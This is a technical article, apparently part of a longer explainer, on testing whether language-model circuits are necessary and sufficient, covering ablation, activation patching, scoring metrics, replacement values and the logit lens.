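# Embedding-space analysis and circuit ablation: testing whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a reasoning task

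## What circuits, necessity and sufficiency mean here

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining its internal parts as well as its behaviour. In much of this work on language models, researchers choose a task, such as completing a syllogism, and claim that a small part of the model, called a circuit, does the task. They often add that the circuit is "necessary and sufficient". They support these claims with two tools. Embedding-space analysis translates vectors inside the model into words from its vocabulary. Circuit ablation removes parts of the model and measures what the rest can still do.

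The word "circuit" comes from work on image models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of features and the weights that connect them. Features are directions in the network's activations that respond to something recognisable, such as a curve. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied the idea to a language task, using whole model components instead of features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the field's history through both works and note recent demands that the field's claims be falsifiable and reproducible. An ablation test can make a circuit claim falsifiable, but only once "necessary" and "sufficient" have fixed meanings, which in this literature differ from those in logic textbooks.

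### A transformer at work on one prompt

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) is based on prompts of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", with letters drawn at random. The valid completion is C. A model that only continues repeated text will answer B, because B followed "all A are" the first time.

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, here fifteen words and punctuation marks. The embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of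 all earlier layers. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

Each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads work in parallel and move information between positions. At the final "are", a head assigns weights to the positions so far. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine where the head reads, and a separate matrix, the OV matrix, determines what it writes when it reads a given token. A head that puts most of its weight on the position of C and has a copying OV matrix will add something like "C" to the stream at the final "are". The MLP is a block of neurons that transforms the vector at one position without using information from any other. Information about C can therefore reach the last position only through attention heads, and most circuit studies concentrate on heads.

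After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position (layer norm) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

To measure success on this prompt one can compare the two candidates directly:

logit difference = logit(C) − logit(B) = ln [ P(C) / P(B) ]

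The second equality holds because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels. A difference of zero means the model gives C and B equal probability, and each additional unit multiplies the odds of C over B by about 2.7. The measure suits circuit work because the residual stream is a sum, so apart from the rescaling, the components' direct contributions to the difference add together. But it ignores every other token, so a model could give C a higher probability than B and still rank a third token above both.

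### Circuits and the indirect-object task

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) formally defines a circuit by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph that links input to output, and its complement is all the edges outside it. Other researchers select whole components instead of edges, in which case the complement is all the other components.

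Such a subset cannot run by itself, because later heads take input from the parts that the researcher has left out. Ablation replaces the missing values with ones that carry no information about the particular input, such as a head's average output over many prompts. Any statement about what a circuit does "alone" therefore depends on which replacement values the researcher chooses.

Much of the testing literature uses as its example the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses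 this task, because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary along controlled dimensions, and the results can be compared with existing literature.

Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, working with previous-token heads, detect the same repetition by another route. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this information to the last position, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The other two classes are negative name movers, which push against the correct name, and backup name movers, which take over copying when the ordinary name movers are removed. In the syllogism prompt, too, the right answer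 is the only candidate that occurs just once.

### From logic to measurement

In logic, necessity and sufficiency are defined by the conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates the standard account with the example that if Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk. Being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. For a circuit, sufficiency in this strict sense would mean that the model does the task whenever the circuit is intact, whatever the state of the rest of the model. Necessity, which neither implies sufficiency nor follows from it, would mean that the model does the task only when the circuit is intact.

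Necessity and sufficiency are nevertheless exactly linked. Ablating the circuit leaves only its complement running, so testing whether the circuit is necessary also tests whether the complement is sufficient. The circuit is dispensable to the extent that the complement can perform the task.

Kim and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating its heads, with everything else preserved, decreases the model's performance. They call it sufficient if the model keeps its original performance when all other heads are ablated. Taken literally, sufficiency is much the stricter standard, because it requires full recovery, while a fall in the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.9 would make a circuit necessary. It is better to treat both as matters of degree, with necessity measuring how far performance falls without the circuit and sufficiency measuring how much remains with the circuit alone. The 26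 heads of the indirect-object circuit are then 87% sufficient by logit difference. Shi and colleagues similarly set strict tests for an ideal circuit and looser ones for "sufficiency" and "partial necessity". Researchers still tend to return to a yes-or-no reading. Mueller (2024) observes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that they measure graded effects and then apply a threshold, so that each component ends up either in the circuit or out of it.

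These degrees depend on several choices, including the set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that results from interventions of this kind hold only for the prompts tested. Neuroscientists face the same limit. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* argues that when an experiment shows that a behaviour does not depend on a brain area, it shows only that the area is dispensable under the conditions tested.

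The score matters as well. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of the indirect-object sentences but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, so a circuit could preserve one figure and not the other. The method of removal also matters. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, so they used averages instead. Finally, sufficiency depends on which other components are left in place. They ablated only attention heads and kept the MLP layers, but the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed. Their 26 heads are therefore sufficient without the other heads only if the MLPs still work.

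### Two heads, three arrangements

An example with two heads and invented numbers shows the difference between necessity and sufficiency. Suppose that only head 1 and head 2 affect the choice between C and B, and that the logit difference is 4 when both work.

| Arrangement | Both heads | Head 1 only | Head 2 only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either can do the job | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| AND: both are needed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
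| Additive: each does half | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the OR case, ablating head 1 changes nothing because head 2 still produces the answer, so head 1 is not necessary. It is sufficient, because it scores the full 4 when run alone. The same holds for head 2. In the AND case, head 2 might depend on something that head 1 writes, as induction heads depend on previous-token heads. Ablating either head destroys the performance, and neither achieves anything alone, so each is necessary but not sufficient. In the additive case, ablating either head removes half the score and running either alone gives half, so each is half necessary and half sufficient.

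When the circuit is the pair of heads, it passes both tests in every row, so we can't tell how each part contributes just from knowing that the whole circuit is necessary and sufficient. In the OR case, a circuit containing only head 1 would pass the sufficiency test perfectly while omitting half of the mechanism, and only the removal test would reveal the omission.

Larger circuits can combine these patterns. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical chains of components, either of which can do the task. No single component is necessary, since the other chain remains, and none is sufficient, since each needs the rest of its own chain. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such causes INUS conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as insufficient but necessary parts of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Ablating one component at a time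 would not reveal either chain.

Mueller compares the case in the OR row to two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would break even if only one of them threw, so a test that removes one cause at a time makes both look irrelevant. He adds that nobody has yet demonstrated such simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model, and that effects in networks are more often additive. Backup heads, which compensate only after an ablation, are a similar case with better evidence.

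Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three arrangements in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They sorted connections into AND, OR and "ADDER" gates, then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the output shifted. Removing one OR connection did little. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two ADDER connections did clearly more than removing one. The results match the gate types partly because of the method, since they had already sorted the connections by their response to similar interventions. Still, the results suggest that the additive row describes something that occurs in a trained model.

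Researchers also use both words in a second sense that is easily confused with the first. In activation patching, they replace a component's output with the value it had on another input. If a value from a normal run restores the behaviour in a run on a corrupted prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda call that value "sufficient to restore" the behaviour. If a value from the corrupted run breaks the behaviour in the normal run, they call the original value "necessary to maintain" it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses the words in the same way.

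Sufficiency to restore an output is the weaker property. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's value from a run in which the head was working is enough to bring back "Prize", but the neuron could not have produced that value with the head ablated.

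### Why two tools

Ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it does. A head whose removal lowers the logit difference might copy C, suppress B, or influence where a later head attends. Vocabulary readouts, which are methods that turn an internal vector or weight matrix into scores over tokens, help distinguish these possibilities. If a head's output raises the score of whatever letter it attends to, copying is a reasonable hypothesis.

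The best-known readout is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final decoding step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there. In GPT-2, the results often went from nonsense in the earliest layers to plausible guesses and then to the final answer. According to the post, the lens shows only some of what is going on. It also works less well on some other models. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no interpretable predictions on GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

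A model may not use the information that a clear readout shows. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) raises this problem for probing classifiers, small models that researchers train to detect a property in a network's activations. The information may be there by coincidence and play no part in the output. Vig and colleagues therefore intervened on the network using mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, and also indirectly, by causing headaches for which patients take aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin has in this example, and measured how much of the effect of changing a word passed through each.

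Ablation descends from lesion studies in neurology, such as Paul Broca's nineteenth-century observation of a patient with defective speech and damage to the left frontal lobe. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* describes how modern neuroscientists inhibit a circuit to test whether it is necessary and activate it to test whether it is sufficient. Language-model researchers can switch off everything except the circuit, which no neurologist can do.

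Embedding-space analysis and ablation gave very different results for the name-mover heads. Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for individual names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding, then checked whether the same name was among the top five output tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers copy names by this measure, but ablating all of them at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

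## Setting up the test: prompts, score and replacement values

Wang and colleagues got the 5% figure for the name movers by replacing the heads' outputs with averages over sentences containing three different names and scoring the model by its logit difference. Anyone who repeats such a test has to choose which prompts to compare, how to find a candidate circuit, how to score the output and what to put in place of a removed component. Each choice affects the final number, sometimes more than the circuit itself does.

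### Contrast prompts

A contrast prompt, also called a corrupted or counterfactual prompt, is a copy of the original prompt with some part changed, usually so that the right answer changes or disappears. Comparing the model's runs on both prompts can reveal only the components that respond to the difference between them. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This pair can locate components that deal with the two people, but not components that prepare the model to name a country, because those behave the same way in both runs.

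For an indirect-object sentence whose names run "John and Mary … John", they list several possible changes, including these:

| Names in the contrast prompt | What changes | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The right name and its position | Both the name and the position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right name, but not its position | The name alone |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice any more | Detection of the repetition |
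| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names | Every component the task depends on |

The choice of contrast prompt can change which heads a search finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched for the three name-mover heads. When they changed only the second "John" to "Mary", their search with the logit difference found one of the three. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every technique they tried found all three. The contrast prompt also helps define the task. If it swaps in a random name, the test concerns how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

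Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when searching for a circuit, because they narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit supposedly handles. The two prompts in a pair should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions correspond. The model should also be able to do the task. GPT-2 small answers only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions in one benchmark correctly, so a multiple-choice circuit would have little behavior to explain. A circuit should be tested on different prompts from those used to find it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched on 300 pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is", and tested on 40 others.

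### From patching to a candidate circuit

Researchers usually find a candidate circuit by activation patching, which takes three runs. They run the model on the original prompt and store the output of each component. They then run it on the contrast prompt. Finally they repeat the contrast run while overwriting one component's output with the stored value. If the original answer comes back, that component carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. They usually express the effect as a fraction:

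patching effect = (patched score − contrast score) / (original score − contrast score)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it restored the original score. Repeating the third run for every head shows which heads matter most.

This direction is called denoising. Noising instead puts values from the contrast run into the original run to see what stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If the task needs both of two heads (an AND arrangement), noising finds both, but denoising only one achieves nothing because the other still has its contrast value. If either head is enough (an OR arrangement), denoising finds both, but noising one at a time finds neither. A search in only one direction can therefore miss heads that the other would find.

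Patching whole heads one at a time also misses parts of a circuit. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as found if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. Every head they found belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but they missed many of its other heads. They concluded that finding the full circuit had required both manual inspection and path patching, a more precise method.

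Path patching changes what a head sends only along selected routes. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they substituted its value from a three-name prompt, but only along the direct route to the logits, which runs through the residual stream and the MLPs and bypasses later heads. They identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 as name movers because patching them sharply lowered the logit difference, and two others as negative name movers because patching them raised it. They then looked for earlier heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found the S-inhibition heads.

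In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), the model must complete prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The contrast prompts replace the last two digits of the starting year with 01. A component that normally favours years after 12 will, when patched, favour years after 01, so wrong answers such as 05 become more likely. To test whether attention layer 10 matters to the MLP in the same layer, the paper patches only the two routes that run from the attention layer through that MLP to the output. Ordinary patching would also have changed what the attention layer sends everywhere else.

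In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) turned the method into a general test. The researcher lists the paths thought to matter, feeds a different input through all the others and measures how much the output changes. They applied the test to induction heads in a two-layer model. They started from the simplest published account, in which an induction head depends on a previous-token head and on the tokens themselves, and found that it explained 28.2% of the heads' effect. Allowing the induction heads to also read the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%, which still left about half of the effect unexplained.

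Patching produces only a candidate circuit, because the effect of a group of components may differ from the sum of their separate effects. An exact search can also take a lot of compute, since it needs one run per component or connection. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

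### Choosing a score

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the other available scores. It adds up across components, changes smoothly, and is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. But it can mislead on a contrast prompt, where the model often strongly favours the wrong name. A patch that simply damages the model will push its output towards a uniform distribution, which lowers the wrong name's logit and improves the logit difference without restoring any correct information. This can be detected by checking the two logits separately.

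Probability is easier to understand, but how much a component changes it depends on the starting probability. Suppose that a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. This would raise a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.9%. The first increase is more than forty times as large as the second, even though the head's effect on the logit is the same.

Using probability as the score can also miss components that suppress the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the original name had an average probability of 3% in the contrast run, so patching could lower it by at most three percentage points on average. They therefore detected only one of the two negative name movers using probability, but both using the logit difference, which has no lower limit. Log probability has no lower limit either, but it barely changes once the right answer's logit is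 far above the others.

Accuracy records only whether the right answer comes first. If the logit difference on a prompt falls from 3.0 to 0.9, the right name still scores higher than the wrong one, so accuracy between the two does not change. But a small change in logits can also change the top answer on many prompts at once. In *Explaining the Explainer*, for example, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that writes equations to fit numerical data. Using a score based on logits, they found a 47-component circuit for producing the logarithm symbol. The circuit's normalised logit score was 0.23, against 0.31 for the full model. Yet the full model ranked the logarithm first on 31% of the test expressions, while the circuit never did and usually ranked it second.

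The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution P of the full model with the distribution Q of the altered one:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln [ P(t) / Q(t) ], summed over every token t

It equals zero only if the two distributions are identical. It therefore captures changes to a third token's probability that don't affect the logit difference, and it penalises a circuit that outperforms the model as well as one that falls short. But it also captures changes unrelated to the task, and its value alone doesn't show whether performance improved or declined. Since computing a score takes little compute compared with running the model, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several and investigating any disagreement.

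### What replaces a removed component

A component's output contains both information about the current prompt and a constant part that later components may depend on. Replacement values differ in how much of each they remove.

| Replacement | What it destroys | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole output, including its constant part | Nothing |
| Noise on the input tokens | Much of the information about those tokens | Information about other tokens, and sometimes enough to recover the answer |
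| Mean over reference prompts | Whatever varies among those prompts | Whatever they have in common |
| Value from a random prompt | Information about the current prompt | Information about a different prompt |
| Value from a matched contrast prompt | The difference between the two prompts | Everything the two share |
| Optimised constant | All information about the current prompt | The constant that does least harm |

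Zero has no special meaning for most components. If later parts of a model rely on a head producing roughly the same output every time, setting that output to zero breaks them even when the head contributes nothing specific to the task. Replacing the output with its mean over a set of reference prompts keeps the constant part, but the researcher has to choose those prompts. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names because means over ordinary indirect-object sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice. They also averaged separately within each sentence template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

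Researchers usually add noise to the token embeddings, so it affects everything computed from them. Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing information. On ordinary prompts, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. After a name swap, they attended just as strongly to the name that was now correct. With noise instead, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' original outputs fully recovered the logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens where possible.

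Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model needs, while spoofing inserts false or contradictory information. If a head's output normally encodes "Mary", replacing it with the output from a sentence about Susan does both, and the fall in performance may be due more to the false "Susan" than to the missing "Mary".

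To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage. Let M(x) be the full model's output on prompt x, and let M(x; a) be its output with the component fixed at a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L( M(x; a), M(x) ) over the prompts

where L is a loss that measures how far the two outputs differ. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular one, and no other replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower average loss. On the indirect-object task, the damage from optimal ablation was, for the median component, 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 18% of that from random values and 33% of that from means. Li and Janson attribute the remaining damage under those other methods to spoofing. By this reckoning, most of the harm in an ordinary ablation of a single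 component comes from the replacement value and not from the loss of information.

A matched contrast prompt also limits spoofing, because the replacement matches the original in nearly every respect. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation, because the replacement still depends on the prompt and may contain useful information about it. Of the other methods they compared with it, optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Matched prompts are hard to construct for many tasks, but optimal ablation does not need them.

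Researchers have to refit the optimal constants for each candidate circuit, because the best values depend on what else they have removed. If removing a circuit causes serious damage even with these constants, the evidence that the model needs the circuit is strong. But when researchers test the circuit alone, the constants help it perform as well as possible, so a good result is weaker evidence that the circuit is sufficient. Using optimal constants and keeping 1,000 connections, Li and Janson found circuits whose KL divergence from the full model was 32% lower than the best result with contrast prompts and 88% lower than the best with random values.

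### Nodes, edges and token positions

Ablating a node, such as a head, changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. A circuit defined by its edges is therefore a more detailed hypothesis. Suppose an S-inhibition head influences a name mover and also affects the output directly. If the circuit diagram includes only the first connection, a test on nodes will still keep both, and the second may contribute to the score unnoticed.

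An even finer test separates every complete path from input to output. This is usually impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Researchers must also decide whether a head belongs to the circuit everywhere or only at certain token positions. In the indirect-object circuit, the duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and the name movers act at the end of the prompt. Counted only at the positions where they act, Wang and colleagues' 26 heads make up 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. To test a circuit defined this way, a researcher keeps each head only at its listed positions and ablates it everywhere else.

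### Four runs and three scores

With these choices fixed, the test itself needs only four runs, each averaged over the test prompts. Here they are with invented logit differences:

| Run | Symbol | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | F | 3.0 |
| Everything ablated | E | 0.2 |
| Circuit alone (complement ablated) | C | 2.6 |
| Circuit removed (complement kept) | R | 0.9 |

"Everything" means every component that the researcher might have put in the circuit. In a study that considers only attention heads, none of the four runs ablates the MLPs. The run with everything ablated gives the model's score without the candidate components. The difference F − E, here 2.8, is the performance that a circuit has to explain.

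The faithfulness score is the share of that performance that the circuit keeps on its own:

faithfulness = (C − E) / (F − E) = (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4 / 2.8 = 0.86

The completeness score is the share that survives when the circuit is gone:

completeness = (R − E) / (F − E) = (0.9 − 0.2) / 2.8 = 0.7 / 2.8 = 0.25

Despite the name, a low completeness score is good. Arora and colleagues, who use these formulas, give 1 as the ideal for faithfulness and 0 as the ideal for completeness. The removal score avoids this confusion by measuring the share of performance lost:

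removal = (F − R) / (F − E) = (3.0 − 0.9) / 2.8 = 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75

The removal score always equals one minus the completeness score. The full performance F − E is the sum of the part lost on removal, F − R, and the part that survives, R − E, so dividing each part by F − E gives two shares that add up to 1. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses the removal score and calls it "kill".

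Faithfulness and completeness would add up to 1 if the circuit and its complement contributed separate amounts. Here they add up to 1.11, which suggests that some of the performance can come from either. Reporting raw values along with the shares is also useful, because a model that has lost three quarters of its score may still choose correctly most of the time. With the circuit removed, a logit difference of 0.9 still corresponds to odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the right answer.

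E, the score with everything ablated, depends heavily on the replacement values. With means, the model usually has no basis for choosing, and E is close to zero. With values from a contrast prompt that has the opposite answer, the model gives that answer, and E might be −3.0. If C and R stayed at 2.6 and 0.9, faithfulness would rise to 5.6 / 6.0 = 0.93 and the removal score would fall to 2.1 / 6.0 = 0.35. In practice C and R would change too, but the same share may still represent very different amounts of performance in two studies.

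Sometimes this run shows that a test cannot work. When Van Breda and Acar replaced every component under study with values from altered inputs, the symbol for addition was still among the model's top three guesses 99% of the time, which left almost nothing for a circuit to explain by that measure.

Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% without this baseline. The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and their circuit alone fell 0.46 short, at 3.10. Dividing 3.10 by 3.56 gives 0.87. With the invented numbers, the same shortcut gives 2.6 / 3.0, which is also 0.87, instead of 0.86. Leaving out E makes little difference when E is close to zero, but it can make a large difference otherwise.

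### How much the choices matter

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined whether published faithfulness scores would hold under reasonable changes in method in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They divide an ablation test into six choices and treat the output score as a seventh. The right-hand column lists the choices Wang and colleagues made to get their 87%.

| Choice | Main options | The 87% test |
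|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads, MLPs, neurons | Heads |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, full paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, value from another prompt | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those in the circuit | Those in the circuit |
| Direction | Destroy the original signal, or restore it in a contrast run | Destroy |
| Set to change | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

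The last two choices together give four tests. On an original prompt, ablating the circuit should destroy performance, and ablating its complement should leave performance intact. On a contrast prompt, restoring the circuit's original values should bring performance back, and restoring the complement's should not. Restoring the circuit is not equivalent to ablating its complement, because the restored signal can leave the circuit and reach the output through connections that the circuit does not include. Ablating all the edges outside the circuit blocks those connections. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched on all six choices.

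They then retested the indirect-object circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Using replacement values from other prompts gave lower scores than using means, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions in the circuit, consistently lowered the scores. Depending on the combination of these choices, the score could be above 100% or below 0%, compared with the published 87%. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as edges at particular positions, so testing those edges at those positions matches their claim best. That test gave a median score well above 100%, which is itself hard to interpret.

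Faithfulness was also higher when the giver's name came first in the opening clause than when it came second. It rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the means. Wang and colleagues had used about seven sentences per template.

Even the order of the arithmetic changes the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. One could also compute a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Take two prompts with invented values:

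| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.0 | 142% |

The ratio of the averages is 3.0 / 3.25, or 92%, while the average of the ratios is 142%. The gap comes from the second prompt, where the full model scores the right name only slightly higher than the wrong one, so a modest change becomes a large percentage. If the full model's difference on that prompt were 0.01, the ratio would be 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and averaging the ratios gave them substantially higher results for the real circuit. The ratio of averages is less vulnerable to such prompts, but it lets overshooting on some prompts offset undershooting on others.

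This offsetting happens in practice. Faithfulness varied widely between prompts, and the middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid the problem in their main measure by taking the size of the discrepancy on each prompt before averaging. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

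Two other circuits were similarly sensitive to the choice of replacement values. One completes descriptions of a Python function's arguments in a four-layer model without MLPs. When Miller and colleagues tested its edges, it did much better with means than with values from other prompts. The other circuit retrieves which of three sports an athlete plays. With every component ablated, accuracy was about 33%, or chance, when the replacements were means. It was 0% when they came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, because those values pointed to that other sport. With such values, the circuit itself also scored 0%. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so this result does not refute it.

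These tests leave open whether one method is right and the others are wrong. To find out, Miller and colleagues used Tracr models, tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the algorithm is known exactly. One of them reports, at each position in a string, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The model uses the connection from the input to the second-layer attention head only to get each token's position. If the replacement value comes from another string, that information is preserved, because the third token is third in every string, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. If the replacement is zero, the information is lost and the connection must be included.

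So even when the program is known, there are two correct circuits, and the choice between them depends on whether finding a token's position counts as part of the task. This choice affects how search methods are judged. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three automatic search methods on such models, treating the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit. The methods themselves used values from other inputs, and they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit to match the type of ablation, and adapted the methods to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

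Li and Janson found something similar in a trained model when they compared the hand-built indirect-object circuit with the best circuits their search could find. With optimal constants as replacement values, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built circuit's. With the other replacements, circuits with fewer edges had losses 84% to 85% lower. The hand-built circuit thus looks close to the best possible only when optimal constants are used.

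### Attempts at a standard

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, wrote that measures for evaluating circuits were "largely not standardized" and proposed a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four tasks, from indirect objects to school science questions. Each test prompt comes with fixed contrast prompts, and the score is the faithfulness formula above with the logit difference. MIB ranks methods for finding circuits, so it does not assess one circuit at a time. A method submits circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and MIB summarises the faithfulness f(k) at each proportion k in two ways:

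CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is higher for methods that find components helpful to the task. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is lower for methods whose circuits behave like the model, including its mistakes. The two metrics can rank methods differently when circuits score higher than the full model. If a method's circuits score 1.3 at nearly every size, its CPR is about 1.3, better than the 1.0 of a perfect copy of the model, but its CMD is 0.3, worse than the copy's 0.

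MIB has brought some agreement. The organisers of a 2025 competition adopted it as their framework, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several search methods worked particularly well. But MIB cannot show which replacement value is best, because it tests every circuit with contrast-prompt values. Circuits found with those values scored better than circuits found with means or optimised constants, which Mueller and colleagues expected because of how the circuits were tested.

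Researchers increasingly agree on the normalised formula, but papers from 2026 still differ on the replacement values and on how to summarise the results. Arora and colleagues replace ablated components with means and report completeness as well as faithfulness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use values from contrast prompts, and they criticise CPR because it gives higher scores to circuits that overshoot. They also object that both MIB summaries give a circuit's growth from 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as its growth from 50% to 51%, by which point nearly any method has recovered the behaviour. Their alternative gives more weight to small circuits. Van Breda and Acar wrote in February 2026 that activation patching "lacks consensus", and their own comparison favoured means and accuracy, both the opposite of MIB's choices.

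## Reading what a component writes, in vocabulary terms

Vocabulary readouts, the other tool for testing a circuit, differ in what they translate into vocabulary terms (the whole residual stream, one component's output or a head's weights) and in how they account for later layers.

A model that completes the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" with "red" would normally have to identify Mars first, although "Mars" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. If a readout ranks "Mars" near the top of the vocabulary at some layer, "Mars" is a candidate for the intermediate step, and a researcher can look for the heads that wrote it.

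### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final decoding step, normalisation and then the unembedding matrix W_U, to the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ at one token position:

scores = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

Sorting the scores gives every token a rank, and doing this at every layer shows where "Mars" or "red" rises to the top. At the last layer the scores are the model's own output, so *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, leaves that layer out of its results.

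Barez and colleagues write the formula without the final normalisation. Leaving it out can change which token comes first, because the normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. It also divides every score by the same positive number, but that alone would not change the ranking.

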